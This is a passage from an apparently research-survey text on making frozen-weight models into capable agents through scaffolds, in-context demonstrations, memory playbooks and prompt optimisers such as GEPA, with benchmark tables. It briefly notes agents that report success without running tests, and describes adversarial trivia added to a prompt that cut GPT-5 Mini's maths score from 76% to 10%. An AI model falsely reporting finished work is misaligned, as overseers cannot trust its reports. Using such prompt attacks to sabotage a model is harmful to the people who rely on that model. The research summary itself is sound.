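The choice of scaffold made almost no difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but their scores were too close to 100% to show much of one. Inkling did 5.8 points better with the shell alone than with Pi's larger set of tools. The shell's simplicity also helps people compare models. *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild whole programs, uses mini-SWE-agent because it has no hand-made tools that might favour one model. SWE-bench also uses mini-SWE-agent for the default ranking on SWE-bench Verified.

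A small experiment in *AgentBetta* (2026) had the opposite result. On eight tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each tried twice with a strict limit on calls to the model, SWE-agent succeeded in 75% of runs and a plain *ReAct* loop in none. Eight tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that good tools still matter when calls to the model are strictly limited.

One plausible explanation for the change since 2024 is that developers now train models extensively to use a shell, so models need less help from the scaffold. If so, the older experiments may be the better guide to an untrainable model that was never trained to act. They suggest that such a model would need carefully designed tools, which could raise its success rate by more than half. But the improved GPT-4 Turbo agent still failed on 82% of the tasks.

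### Where the loop breaks

The scaffold can run an action only if it can parse the model's output. A model may leave out a marker, call a tool that doesn't exist or write two commands where the scaffold expects one. A base model may also keep writing and make up the observation. SWE-agent responded to malformed output with an error message and another try, then deleted all but the first of these messages to keep them from filling the context. Repeated retries can waste a whole run, so the experiments in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) stopped mini-SWE-agent after three malformed replies in a row.

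Correctly formatted actions can also fail. In more than half of SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo, the interface rejected at least one edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. A failed edit stays in the record, and the model may continue the pattern by producing more failed edits.

The same mechanism can cause repetition. Yao and colleagues saw PaLM get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Ordinary code can easily detect this. Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding scaffold, stops after five identical tool calls in a row, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. These checks save money, but the model may still not produce a better next step.

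Agents can lose track of a task when the record is too short or too long. A summary may leave out an error message that matters later. Keeping everything can also hurt performance, as it did in the SWE-agent experiment, where old observations included outdated versions of files. Compaction rules have to be set before anyone knows what the model will need. A scaffold can save the full record to a file, but the model then has to detect that something is missing and look for it.

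Some agents stop too early. A conversation model may describe a repair and end its turn without making it, or report success without running the tests. Hermes, another open-source scaffold, rejects a final answer if the model has not checked the code since last changing it. This is probably a good rule. Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success, although runs that were already going well may have been more likely to reach that stage.

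Agents also often run for too long. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* added a count of the commands used to every observation because agents tended to spend their entire budget exploring and submit nothing. *ProgramBench* warns the model when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain.

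Better loop code would not fix most of SWE-agent's failures. Yang and colleagues used a language model to classify 248 unsuccessful runs, and it attributed 52.0% to a repair that was wrong or too narrow and 23.4% to a series of failed edits. In the first group, the agent had usually managed to change the code, but the solution its model produced was not good enough.

### Anyone can download a scaffold

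A developer who publishes untrainable weights cannot assume that scaffolds will be hard to find. In August 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a developer preview of DeepSeek Harness, which InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness* (2026) describes as open-source software for building autonomous agents. Users can start it with one command or download the full source code. According to DeepSeek, it includes a minimal mode with only a shell and a file editor, and another mode for building new modes from plugins.

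There are many alternatives. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) covers 246 open-source repositories of scaffolds and related tools for software development. About 208,000 people had bookmarked OpenCode on the code-sharing site GitHub, and about 246,000 had bookmarked Hermes. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, had been public since March 2023. Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven scaffolds, all with officially published source code except Claude Code, for which they used a leaked copy. Google is replacing Gemini CLI with a closed program, but the last open version remains available.

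These programs don't need a hosted model. Grootendorst and a co-author wrote TinyAgent, a teaching scaffold of around 600 lines that turns Gemma 4, an open model, into an agent on the user's own computer. Barbaste and colleagues' paper includes a working scaffold of about 90 lines. A competent programmer could write another in an afternoon, even if no public repositories were available.

The public scaffolds also leave it to the model to decide whether to refuse harmful work. Barbaste and colleagues found no instruction to refuse harmful requests in any of the eleven systems' prompts, only operational rules such as not deleting a project's history or revealing passwords.

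## Teaching a frozen model by example

A scaffold gives a model tools but no practice in using them. Someone who could train the weights might supply that practice by fine-tuning on trajectories, the full records of an agent's thoughts, actions and observations on past tasks. Someone who can't train the weights can put a few trajectories in the prompt as demonstrations. Each cycle of the agent loop then computes

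(r_t, a_t) ~ p_θ( · | D, q, h_{t−1}),

where D stands for the demonstrations and everything else, including the fixed weights θ, is as before.

Demonstrations are simple when a task needs only one answer. A prompt for sorting customers' messages might contain ten messages, each with its correct category. Agent tasks are harder to demonstrate. A trajectory can be thousands of tokens long, and most of it may be irrelevant to the agent's current step. Training tasks often come with a way to check the result but no worked solution. The developer also has to decide whether to show a whole trajectory or a fragment, whether to show it at every step or only one, and where in the prompt to put it, since models tend to be influenced more by text near the end.

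### The AppWorld experiment

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), Gupta, Singh and colleagues tested these choices on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores. It simulates nine apps, including Gmail, Venmo, Spotify and Amazon, and the agent operates them by writing Python code that can call any of 457 commands. One task is to request $13 publicly on Venmo from a friend called Stacy, with the note "For yesterday's meal". The agent has to look up Venmo's commands, log in, find Stacy's account and send the request. Automatic tests then check that it made the required changes and no others. The benchmark has 244 scenarios, each with three variants.

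The researchers first needed a pool of worked trajectories. Writing them by hand would have taken too long, so they had GPT-4o produce them from 147 tasks reserved for training and development:

1. Software takes an unsolved task and finds the most similar task that the agent has already solved.
2. GPT-4o attempts the unsolved task with the solved one in its prompt as a demonstration.
3. AppWorld's tests check the result. A successful trajectory joins the pool, and a failed task waits for the next round.

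As the pool grew, the agent had better examples for the tasks that remained. It eventually solved 141 of the 147 tasks. The procedure needs an automatic check of success, but no weight updates.

For each new task, software then chose demonstrations by comparing the task's description with those in the pool. Picking the two closest matches can waste a slot. If the task is to find a bill in Gmail and request half of it on Venmo, both matches might be about Venmo. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the pair together. Their method looks for the set Z that maximises

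Σ_i max_{z ∈ Z} s(x_i, z),

where x_i is one piece of the new task's description and s measures how well an example's description matches it. Each piece counts only its best match, so once the set has a good Venmo example, a Gmail example adds more than a second Venmo one.

The table gives GPT-4o's results on the 168 ordinary test tasks. "Repeated runs" is the share of tasks it completed in multiple runs, a form of all-runs success. "All variants" is the share of scenarios in which it completed all three versions.

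| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks completed | Repeated runs | All variants | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed, written by hand | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One random, from the pool | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One similar, from the pool | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two random, from the pool | 58.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 13.8 |
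| Two chosen together | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

A single random trajectory provided more than three quarters of the total gain in tasks completed. It could not have contained the solution to most of the test tasks, so it probably helped by showing how to work in AppWorld, such as by reading a command's documentation before using it. Relevance improved reliability more, since replacing the random trajectory with one from a similar task added 5.1 points to tasks completed but 13.6 points on repeated runs. With no example trajectory, GPT-4o often completed a task in one run and failed it in another, but with two well-chosen ones it nearly always repeated its successes.

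Whole trajectories are expensive because the scaffold resends them at every step. Each one adds on the order of 100,000 tokens per task, and using two instead of one raised the average cost of a task by 40%. Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with snippets. After each step, software searches the pool for thoughts similar to the one the agent has just written. It places up to two matches at the end of the prompt for a single step. Each match comes with its action, its result and the step that followed. Snippets generally helped at very little cost, but the best pair of full trajectories scored 65.8% with or without them.

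Another way to shorten the examples worked less well. The researchers had GPT-4o divide each task into subtasks before starting, then showed it trajectories for similar subtasks. This agent did worse than the ordinary loop even with more examples, probably because it had to plan before it had seen anything.

Gains were smaller on the benchmark's 417 harder tasks, which involve apps that don't appear in any of the demonstrations. GPT-4o completed 33.6% of them with the fixed trajectory and 38.7% with the selected pair, a gain of 5.1 points, compared with 15.2 points on the ordinary tasks.

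Gupta and colleagues also compared these results with published scores for eleven agents that other researchers had trained for AppWorld, all built on the open model Qwen-2.5-32B. GPT-4o with demonstrations beat ten of them on the ordinary tasks. The best of the eleven, trained by reinforcement learning, completed 71.3% of the ordinary tasks and 45.7% of the harder ones. We can't tell from these scores how demonstrations compare with training, because GPT-4o and Qwen are different models. OpenAI had also post-trained GPT-4o, so its score reflects both that training and the demonstrations.

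The trajectories can come from a different model than the one that uses them. The smaller GPT-4o-mini completed 14.3 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, in 40% fewer steps, when it was given selected trajectories and snippets from GPT-4o instead of the fixed trajectory. Someone with a weak untrainable model could record a stronger model's trajectories and use them as demonstrations.

### The same trajectories as examples and as training data

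A fairer comparison of examples with training would use the same model and the same trajectories for both. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) makes such a comparison with GPT-4o-mini. Its agent starts with 4 to 18 human-written examples, attempts many practice tasks, and saves every successful trajectory. At each decision, it retrieves the saved passages most similar to its current situation. It discards failed trajectories, though other agents turn theirs into written lessons.

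They tested it on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores; InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database; and Wordcraft, where it combines elements to make new ones. They found that some successful trajectories made bad examples, because the agent had succeeded despite a mistake and later copied it. So they scored each trajectory by how often the agent succeeded after retrieving it, and kept the highest-scoring one for each practice task. They also grew five collections in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best.

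| GPT-4o-mini's success rate | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| With its own successes added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With both kinds of curation | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned on the curated trajectories | 96% | 79% | 74% |
| Human-written examples only, best of five attempts | 96% | 82% | 72% |

Fine-tuning did better than examples on two benchmarks and worse on the third, never by more than five points, so a builder who couldn't fine-tune the model this way would have lost very little. However, this was the simplest kind of fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the agent's own successes, and reinforcement learning might have added more. OpenAI had also already post-trained GPT-4o-mini, and the tasks were short, with at most 30 steps in ALFWorld and 10 in InterCode-SQL.

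The last row of the table shows pass@5 for the agent before it collected any examples of its own. With the curated examples, the agent's success rate on a single attempt came close to that level but did not exceed it. This suggests that the examples elicited abilities the model already had rather than adding new ones, though the averages could hide a few newly solvable tasks.

The benefit of self-generated examples also depends on whether the agent starts with human-written ones. On Wordcraft, an agent that started with none improved with practice, but after 4,000 tasks it still had not caught up with one that started with a handful. Even the agents that started with human-written examples made most of their improvement in the first quarter of the practice tasks.

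### The layout of a demonstration

People can also record demonstrations by doing a task while software logs their clicks and keystrokes. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 such recordings for tasks in Google Slides. On 43 vaguely described tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, the model passed 33 with no demonstration, 37 with a flat list of actions, and 39 when the same actions were grouped under named subgoals. One task was to add contact details to a slide that had no box for body text. Without a demonstration, the model tried to write in one anyway. The grouped version put four keystrokes under the heading "Open text box tool", and the model followed them consistently.

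The two-task difference between the flat and grouped lists is too small to show that grouping helps. More usefully, no layout made a significant difference on 42 precisely described tasks. The demonstrations here mostly supplied missing instructions, and each one showed how to do the exact task the model had been given.

### Many-shot prompting and its limits

Hundreds of example trajectories might help more than two. GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens fit only a few examples. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes that windows of 128,000 tokens made it possible to include hundreds or thousands, which researchers call many-shot prompting.

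Teaching by example works best where the examples show exactly what output is wanted. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on several single-answer tasks. On one test of extracting information from documents, the model scored 39.7% with no examples, 86.8% with 4 and 89.7% with 32. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 48.0%, 51.9% and 48.8% with the same numbers of examples. The examples could show the model what to extract and how to write it, but they couldn't teach it enough science to answer new questions.

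Upasani and colleagues also found a large difference between a base model and its post-trained version. Given 5,390 examples of bank customers' messages sorted into 77 categories, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 82.3% of new messages correctly, compared with 35.9% for the base version. This suggests that a base model may not learn as much from demonstrations as GPT-4o did, although sorting messages isn't agent work.

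*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested many-shot prompting on tasks that require a series of actions, such as playing chess or tic-tac-toe and controlling a simulated running cheetah. Leading models of late 2024 received up to 512 complete episodes of expert play, filling as many as a million tokens, but no explanation of the rules. In most cases the number of demonstrations made little difference. The models usually lost at chess to a deliberately weakened program, however many expert games they had in context. With the cheetah, one or two demonstrations helped most models but further ones made them worse, an effect the paper calls "in-context interference".

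The exceptions were two of OpenAI's reasoning models, which reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 example games, and Google's Gemini models, which steadily improved at navigating a grid when the prompt gave positions as coordinates. The models could evidently read the demonstrations, because all but one copied the episode well when the test was identical to one in the prompt. They had trouble applying what the expert did to a new situation.

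Today's models are far better at acting, but recent work with robots has run into a similar difficulty. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), Yao, Zou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot with no weight updates and one annotated demonstration per task. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials, ahead of a specialised model trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks (41.4%) but behind the best specialised model (55.3%). Its success rate was 73.2% on short tasks, 27.3% on long ones and 11.3% on those that needed precise contact. Every trial included the demonstration, so the experiment does not show how much it helped. According to *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), earlier work found no overall gain from a single demonstration when a language model controls a robot directly.

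In *JustRUA* (2026), a demonstration taught GPT-6 Astra the plan for a task but not the physical skill to complete it. The model had to use a two-armed robot to add a tile to a row. Without a demonstration, it never passed the tile from one arm to the other. With one, it did, but it then failed to copy the grip needed for the final push, knocked over the row and scored zero.

Longer prompts can also hurt performance by distracting the model. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved for the problem cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%, the opposite of what happened in AppWorld. The retrieved examples came from harder problems and were much longer, and the paper attributes the drop both to their length and to their tendency to distract the model from the question. Choosing examples by similarity is therefore not always safe.

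Several newer methods show the model less material but choose it more carefully. *Encore* (2026) turns recordings of a person operating a robot into a structured record that a coding agent can search, instead of placing entire episodes in the prompt. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) raised success rates by adding short clips of moments that called for a correction. *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to search for examples, inspect them and discard the redundant ones. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 3.5 points higher on questions about images with these examples than with ones found by ordinary similarity search. Its weights did not change, so a developer could use the same approach with a locked model by training only the model that selects the examples.

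### Locating a skill or acquiring one

Researchers disagree about what examples in a prompt do. On one account, they help the model locate a skill it already has. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, analyse a model pretrained on text from a mixture of many hidden tasks. An ideal predictor for such a mixture would compute

p(y | x, D) = Σ_k p(k | D) · p(y | x, k),

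where k ranges over the tasks. The examples D affect only the first factor, the probability that the current task is k. The ability to do each task, p(y | x, k), comes from pretraining. If every example is ten times likelier under translation into French than under any one alternative, three independent examples multiply the odds in favour of French by 1,000. Wies and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can identify the task efficiently in this way, and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

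This account explains why a few examples often provide most of the benefit. It also fits earlier findings, which Xing and colleagues cite, that the format of examples can matter more than whether their answers are correct. A wrong answer in the right format still shows which task the prompt is about.

On the other account, the model can learn something new from the examples. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) describes training a network on sequences of inputs and outputs, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, until it can predict the next output. Because f differs between sequences, the network must infer each new function from the examples, and training builds a procedure for doing this into weights that then stay fixed. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) grants that pretraining strongly shapes how a model interprets examples, but argues that models also seem capable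 of some "real learning", because they can infer too wide a range of functions to have stored them all as a fixed list of skills.

The two accounts are compatible, since a model might locate one skill and learn another, or the skills it locates might include procedures for learning. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found evidence that examples also help a model use what it has just worked out. They assigned fruit names to the points of a grid, gave base models a list of the fruits visited on a random walk, and asked them to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The models did poorly without solved examples but improved when the prompt included some from other grids, with the fruits in different places.

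Measurements of the models' internal activity showed that they built an equally good map of the new grid with or without the examples. Erasing the map hurt their answers more when examples were present, which suggests that the examples made the models rely on it more. Matsutani and colleagues caution that greater use of the map is only one cause of the improvement, since the models could also learn shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely answers. Solved examples from other websites also helped models choose the next step on an unfamiliar site.

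The results from agents mostly fit the first account. One random trajectory was enough for much of the gain in AppWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues' examples improved single attempts only about as much as retrying did, and hundreds of expert games did not produce a competent chess player. If that pattern holds, demonstrations can make an untrainable model much more reliable at tasks it already has the skills for, but they are a poor substitute for skills it lacks. However, much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from short tasks, while agent work usually involves tracking changes or chaining several subtasks together. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that models represent tasks of this kind in a more distributed way.

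## Learning between tasks through memory and rewritten prompts

Sarukkai and colleagues' agent kept its weights fixed and learned from experience by saving whole trajectories. Other systems save short pieces of advice. After failing a household task, for example, a model might read the record of its attempt and write "when something has to be cooled, find the fridge first", and the scaffold would add that sentence to the prompt for later tasks. Some systems save working programs instead.

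Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, write one round of this kind of learning as

τ_t = A(x_t, C_t), and then C_{t+1} = f(C_t, g(τ_t, r_t, C_t)).

Here C_t is everything the scaffold has stored by round t, such as instructions, notes and tools. The agent A attempts the task x_t, producing a trajectory τ_t and a result r_t. A model then writes a diagnosis, g, of what went wrong and why, and f edits the stored material based on that diagnosis. Ordinary training has a similar form, θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L, with a gradient in place of the diagnosis. Vassilyev and colleagues don't claim the two are mathematically equivalent, because a written diagnosis can be vague, contradictory or wrong in ways that a gradient can't.

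### Reflexion and Voyager

Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion in 2023. When their agent failed a task, the model wrote a criticism of the attempt, and the scaffold added it to the prompt for the next attempt. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, point out that such a lesson helps only with the task that produced it, so the agent begins the next task without it. Many real tasks also allow only one attempt, which leaves no retry in which to use the lesson.

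The agent Voyager, from the same year, played the video game Minecraft and kept what it learned for later tasks. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each new task and revised it when the game returned an error. Once a program worked, the scaffold stored it in a library with a description and retrieved it when a later task looked similar. New programs could call old ones, so the agent could build complex skills from simple ones. A stored program is easier to check than advice because software can run it, but it works only where the same commands exist.

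### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

A prompt optimiser stores what it learns in the instructions that the model reads at the start of every task. One widely studied example is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed for any system that calls a language model one or more times. It keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the builder's own, and repeats these steps:

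1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the system on a few practice tasks and save the traces, meaning the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Also save any text that the scoring software produces, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Show a model the prompt, traces, scores and error messages, and have it write a revised prompt.
4. Run the same few tasks with the revision, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
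5. If the score does improve, test the revision on a separate set of selection tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection tasks.

In step 1, GEPA picks from the prompts that have the top score on at least one selection task, leaving out any prompt if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Always picking the best prompt overall would tend to trap the search in refining one approach. Suppose prompt A solves selection tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A solves task 1 and two others. It then picks A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the top score, so later prompts can still use whatever B does right on task 4.

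Rewritten prompts can be much more detailed than the originals. In one system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, the prompt for the second search began as a one-line request for a query. GEPA expanded it into a page of instructions for finding what the first search missed, since that search often covers only one of the things the question is about. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

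### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same request and favours those above the group's average. It changed the model's weights, while GEPA changed only the prompts.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA minus GRPO |
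|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia passages) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | +19.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several passages) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | +13.7 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | +5.2 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | +2.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | +0.7 |
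| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | −6.0 |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% | +5.9 |

GEPA scored 6 percentage points higher than GRPO on average and up to 20 points higher, though these differences appear as "6%" and "20%" in the paper's summary. In relative terms, GEPA's average score was about 12% higher.

The summary also says that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO made the model slightly worse on IFBench, so it is an odd benchmark for comparing efficiency. GEPA's full searches averaged 3,936 runs, about a sixth of GRPO's number.

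GRPO was also a weak baseline. It raised the average score by only 3.7 points, and the HotpotQA score by a single point. Agrawal and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning projects that used hundreds of thousands of runs. Their main experiment trained a small add-on to the weights, though they report a similar result from training all of them. The comparison is good evidence that rewriting a prompt improves scores more than GRPO does over a few thousand runs, but it doesn't show which method would do better with many more. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) separates how efficiently a method searches from what behaviour it can reach at all, and cites work by Chang and Chen (2026) in which GRPO had the advantage on some tasks.

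### What later tests of GEPA found

The HotpotQA gain has not carried over to newer models. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran the official GEPA software on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, GEPA found no prompt better than the original for Qwen, and the prompt it found for DeepSeek made no significant difference. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised Qwen's score from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek's from 85.2% to 90.8%. This was not an exact repeat, since their version of HotpotQA supplied the passages instead of making the model search for them, and they did not rerun GRPO.

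Part of the trouble is that an optimiser tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best, which may just be the luckiest. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the apparent gain from luck alone as roughly

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k),

where k is the number of prompts tried, n the number of selection tasks, and σ the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with n = 100, k = 9 and σ = 0.181, luck alone could produce a gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt had gained 1.3 points on the selection tasks, and it scored 0.8 points below the original on new ones.

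Other tests have had mixed results:

- In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), the aim was to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions only about as often as people do. GEPA spent around 8,000 evaluations without finding a better prompt than the original.
- *ESPO* (2026) started GEPA from the kind of prompt a competent practitioner might write. GEPA kept adding minor rules, and the prompt got longer without getting more accurate.
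- *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tried GEPA on five business tasks. It helped a great deal on questions about past claims, but its prompt for product questions scored 10.4 points below the original. On customer support, every change to the prompt upset the agent's tool calls, so GEPA went back to the original.
- *GEPA-Curator* (2026) found little difference between GEPA with and without its varied pool, although the pool had roughly doubled the gain in Agrawal and colleagues' own test.

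GEPA seems to help most when the starting prompt is bare and the scoring shows clearly what went wrong. Giummarra and colleagues define "headroom" as the difference between a model's current score and the best score that any text in its context could produce with the weights fixed. Nobody can measure headroom directly, but it is the most that any prompt optimiser can gain.

### Playbooks that grow

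GEPA's prompts are fairly short, which may be a drawback for an agent that has to remember the quirks of hundreds of commands. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that models do better with long, detailed notes, but they also found that having a model rewrite such notes is risky. On AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday digital chores, they tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a memory system in which the model updates a store of strategies and code after each task. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes.

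Their own method, usually called ACE, keeps its notes as a list of separate entries, called a playbook, and never rewrites the whole list. Each entry contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, and counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. After each task, one call to the model extracts lessons from the trajectory and another turns them into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. ACE also skips GEPA's step of testing each change before accepting it, and needed 357 runs on AppWorld to GEPA's 1,434.

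The next table gives AppWorld results for DeepSeek-V3.1 with frozen weights, including the share of scenarios completed in all three variants.

| Added to the standard prompt | Ordinary tasks | Ordinary, all variants | Harder tasks | Harder, all variants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 21.6% | 42.4% |
| As many worked examples as would fit | 64.3% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
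| GEPA's instructions | 64.9% | 44.6% | 46.0% | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| ACE playbook | 76.2% | 64.3% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
| ACE playbook, written without access to correct answers | 75.0% | 64.3% | 54.4% | 35.2% | 57.2% |

The playbook improved reliability more than the success rate, as Gupta and colleagues' demonstrations did. It added 12.5 points on ordinary tasks and 21.4 points on completing all three variants of a task. A simpler version, with no separate lesson-extracting step and only one pass through the practice tasks, still achieved about three quarters of the average gain.

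A playbook is an ordinary text file, so one person could build and publish one for an untrainable model. Anyone who had downloaded the model could then use the playbook without repeating the practice.

### Choosing which memories to read

A small playbook fits in every prompt, but a store that keeps growing will eventually be too large, so the scaffold has to select which entries to include. Usually, software converts the new task and each entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to the task's.

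Systems differ mainly in what they store. ExpeL, from 2024, compares pairs of past attempts to extract what Shalev and colleagues call "insights", and uses a voting procedure to keep or drop each one. For a new task, it combines these insights with a few past trajectories. Agent KB, from 2025, pools experience from many kinds of task in one shared store. Dynamic Cheatsheet needs no correct answers, because the model decides what to keep. It occasionally collapses, but when learning during the test itself, it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average on AppWorld from 42.4% to 51.9%. ACE reached 59.5% under the same condition.

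### Learning from groups of attempts and from scores

Researchers at Tencent and two universities adapted GRPO so that it changes only text. Ordinary GRPO gives attempt i at a problem, with reward r_i, the advantage

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, replace this number with a sentence. The model summarises each attempt, compares the successes with the failures, and writes down what made the difference. It then adds, changes or deletes entries in a list of lessons that goes into every later prompt. If all the attempts succeeded or all of them failed, there is nothing to compare and it writes no lesson. GEPA and ACE can learn from a single failed run, but this method depends on the contrast.

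The experiment used 100 mathematics problems, with three rounds and five attempts per problem, and cost about $18. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could run code, rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Comparing attempts seems to matter, because with only one attempt per problem the model gained just 0.4 points on AIME 2024 and 1.4 on AIME 2025. When it wrote the same number of lessons without practising, its scores fell slightly.

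Cai and colleagues emphasise that these scores beat those of models with 32 billion parameters that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning for $10,000 or more. But DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters and was ahead before it had any lessons. Their results for smaller models make a fairer comparison:

| Model, with a tool for running code | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
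| Qwen3-32B | Written lessons, about $4 | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (ReTool), about $10,000 | 29.6% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 49.3% |

The models are from different generations, but they are the same size and started at almost the same level on AIME 2024. Training the weights added 37 points there, compared with 4 from changing the notes. This is some of the clearest evidence that written lessons cannot replace training when the model lacks the underlying skill. The advantage of written lessons is that people can swap them. A frozen model can use one set of notes for mathematics and another for the web, whereas the model trained with ReTool for mathematics fell from 31.9% to 18.3% on a test of web searching.

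A simpler method leaves out the written lessons. The scaffold shows the model its own earlier answers with their scores and asks it to try again, so that the k-th answer is

y_k ~ p_θ( · | q, y_1, r_1, …, y_{k−1}, r_{k−1}).

Monea and colleagues in 2024 and Song and colleagues in 2025 studied in-context reinforcement learning, and Cai and colleagues cite both as showing that language models can learn from scores alone. They describe the method as improving answers to one question at a time, without carrying anything over to the next. A score also contains less information than an error message. Scores show that one answer was better than another, but the model has to work out why.

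### Wrong notes and lost skills

The quality of the notes depends on the feedback used to write them. On AppWorld, ACE did not need correct answers because the apps' error messages showed what had failed. Labelling items in financial documents gives no such signal. When ACE had to learn that task during the test without correct answers, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading signals that get into the notes and affect every later task.

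Harmless-looking text in a prompt can greatly reduce a model's performance. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions to a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score without contradicting the task. A few lines of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, mixed in with the formatting instructions, cut its score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder copied from the instructions instead of an answer.

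Notes can also go out of date, for example when an app changes its commands. People can read them and delete the bad ones, which nobody can do with weights. Correcting notes automatically is harder. Vassilyev and colleagues describe playbooks that swing back and forth because each update reacts to one unusual failure, and fixes for rare cases that overwrite a strategy the agent had already mastered. They borrow remedies from ordinary training, such as learning from several tasks at once and regularly retrying old failures.

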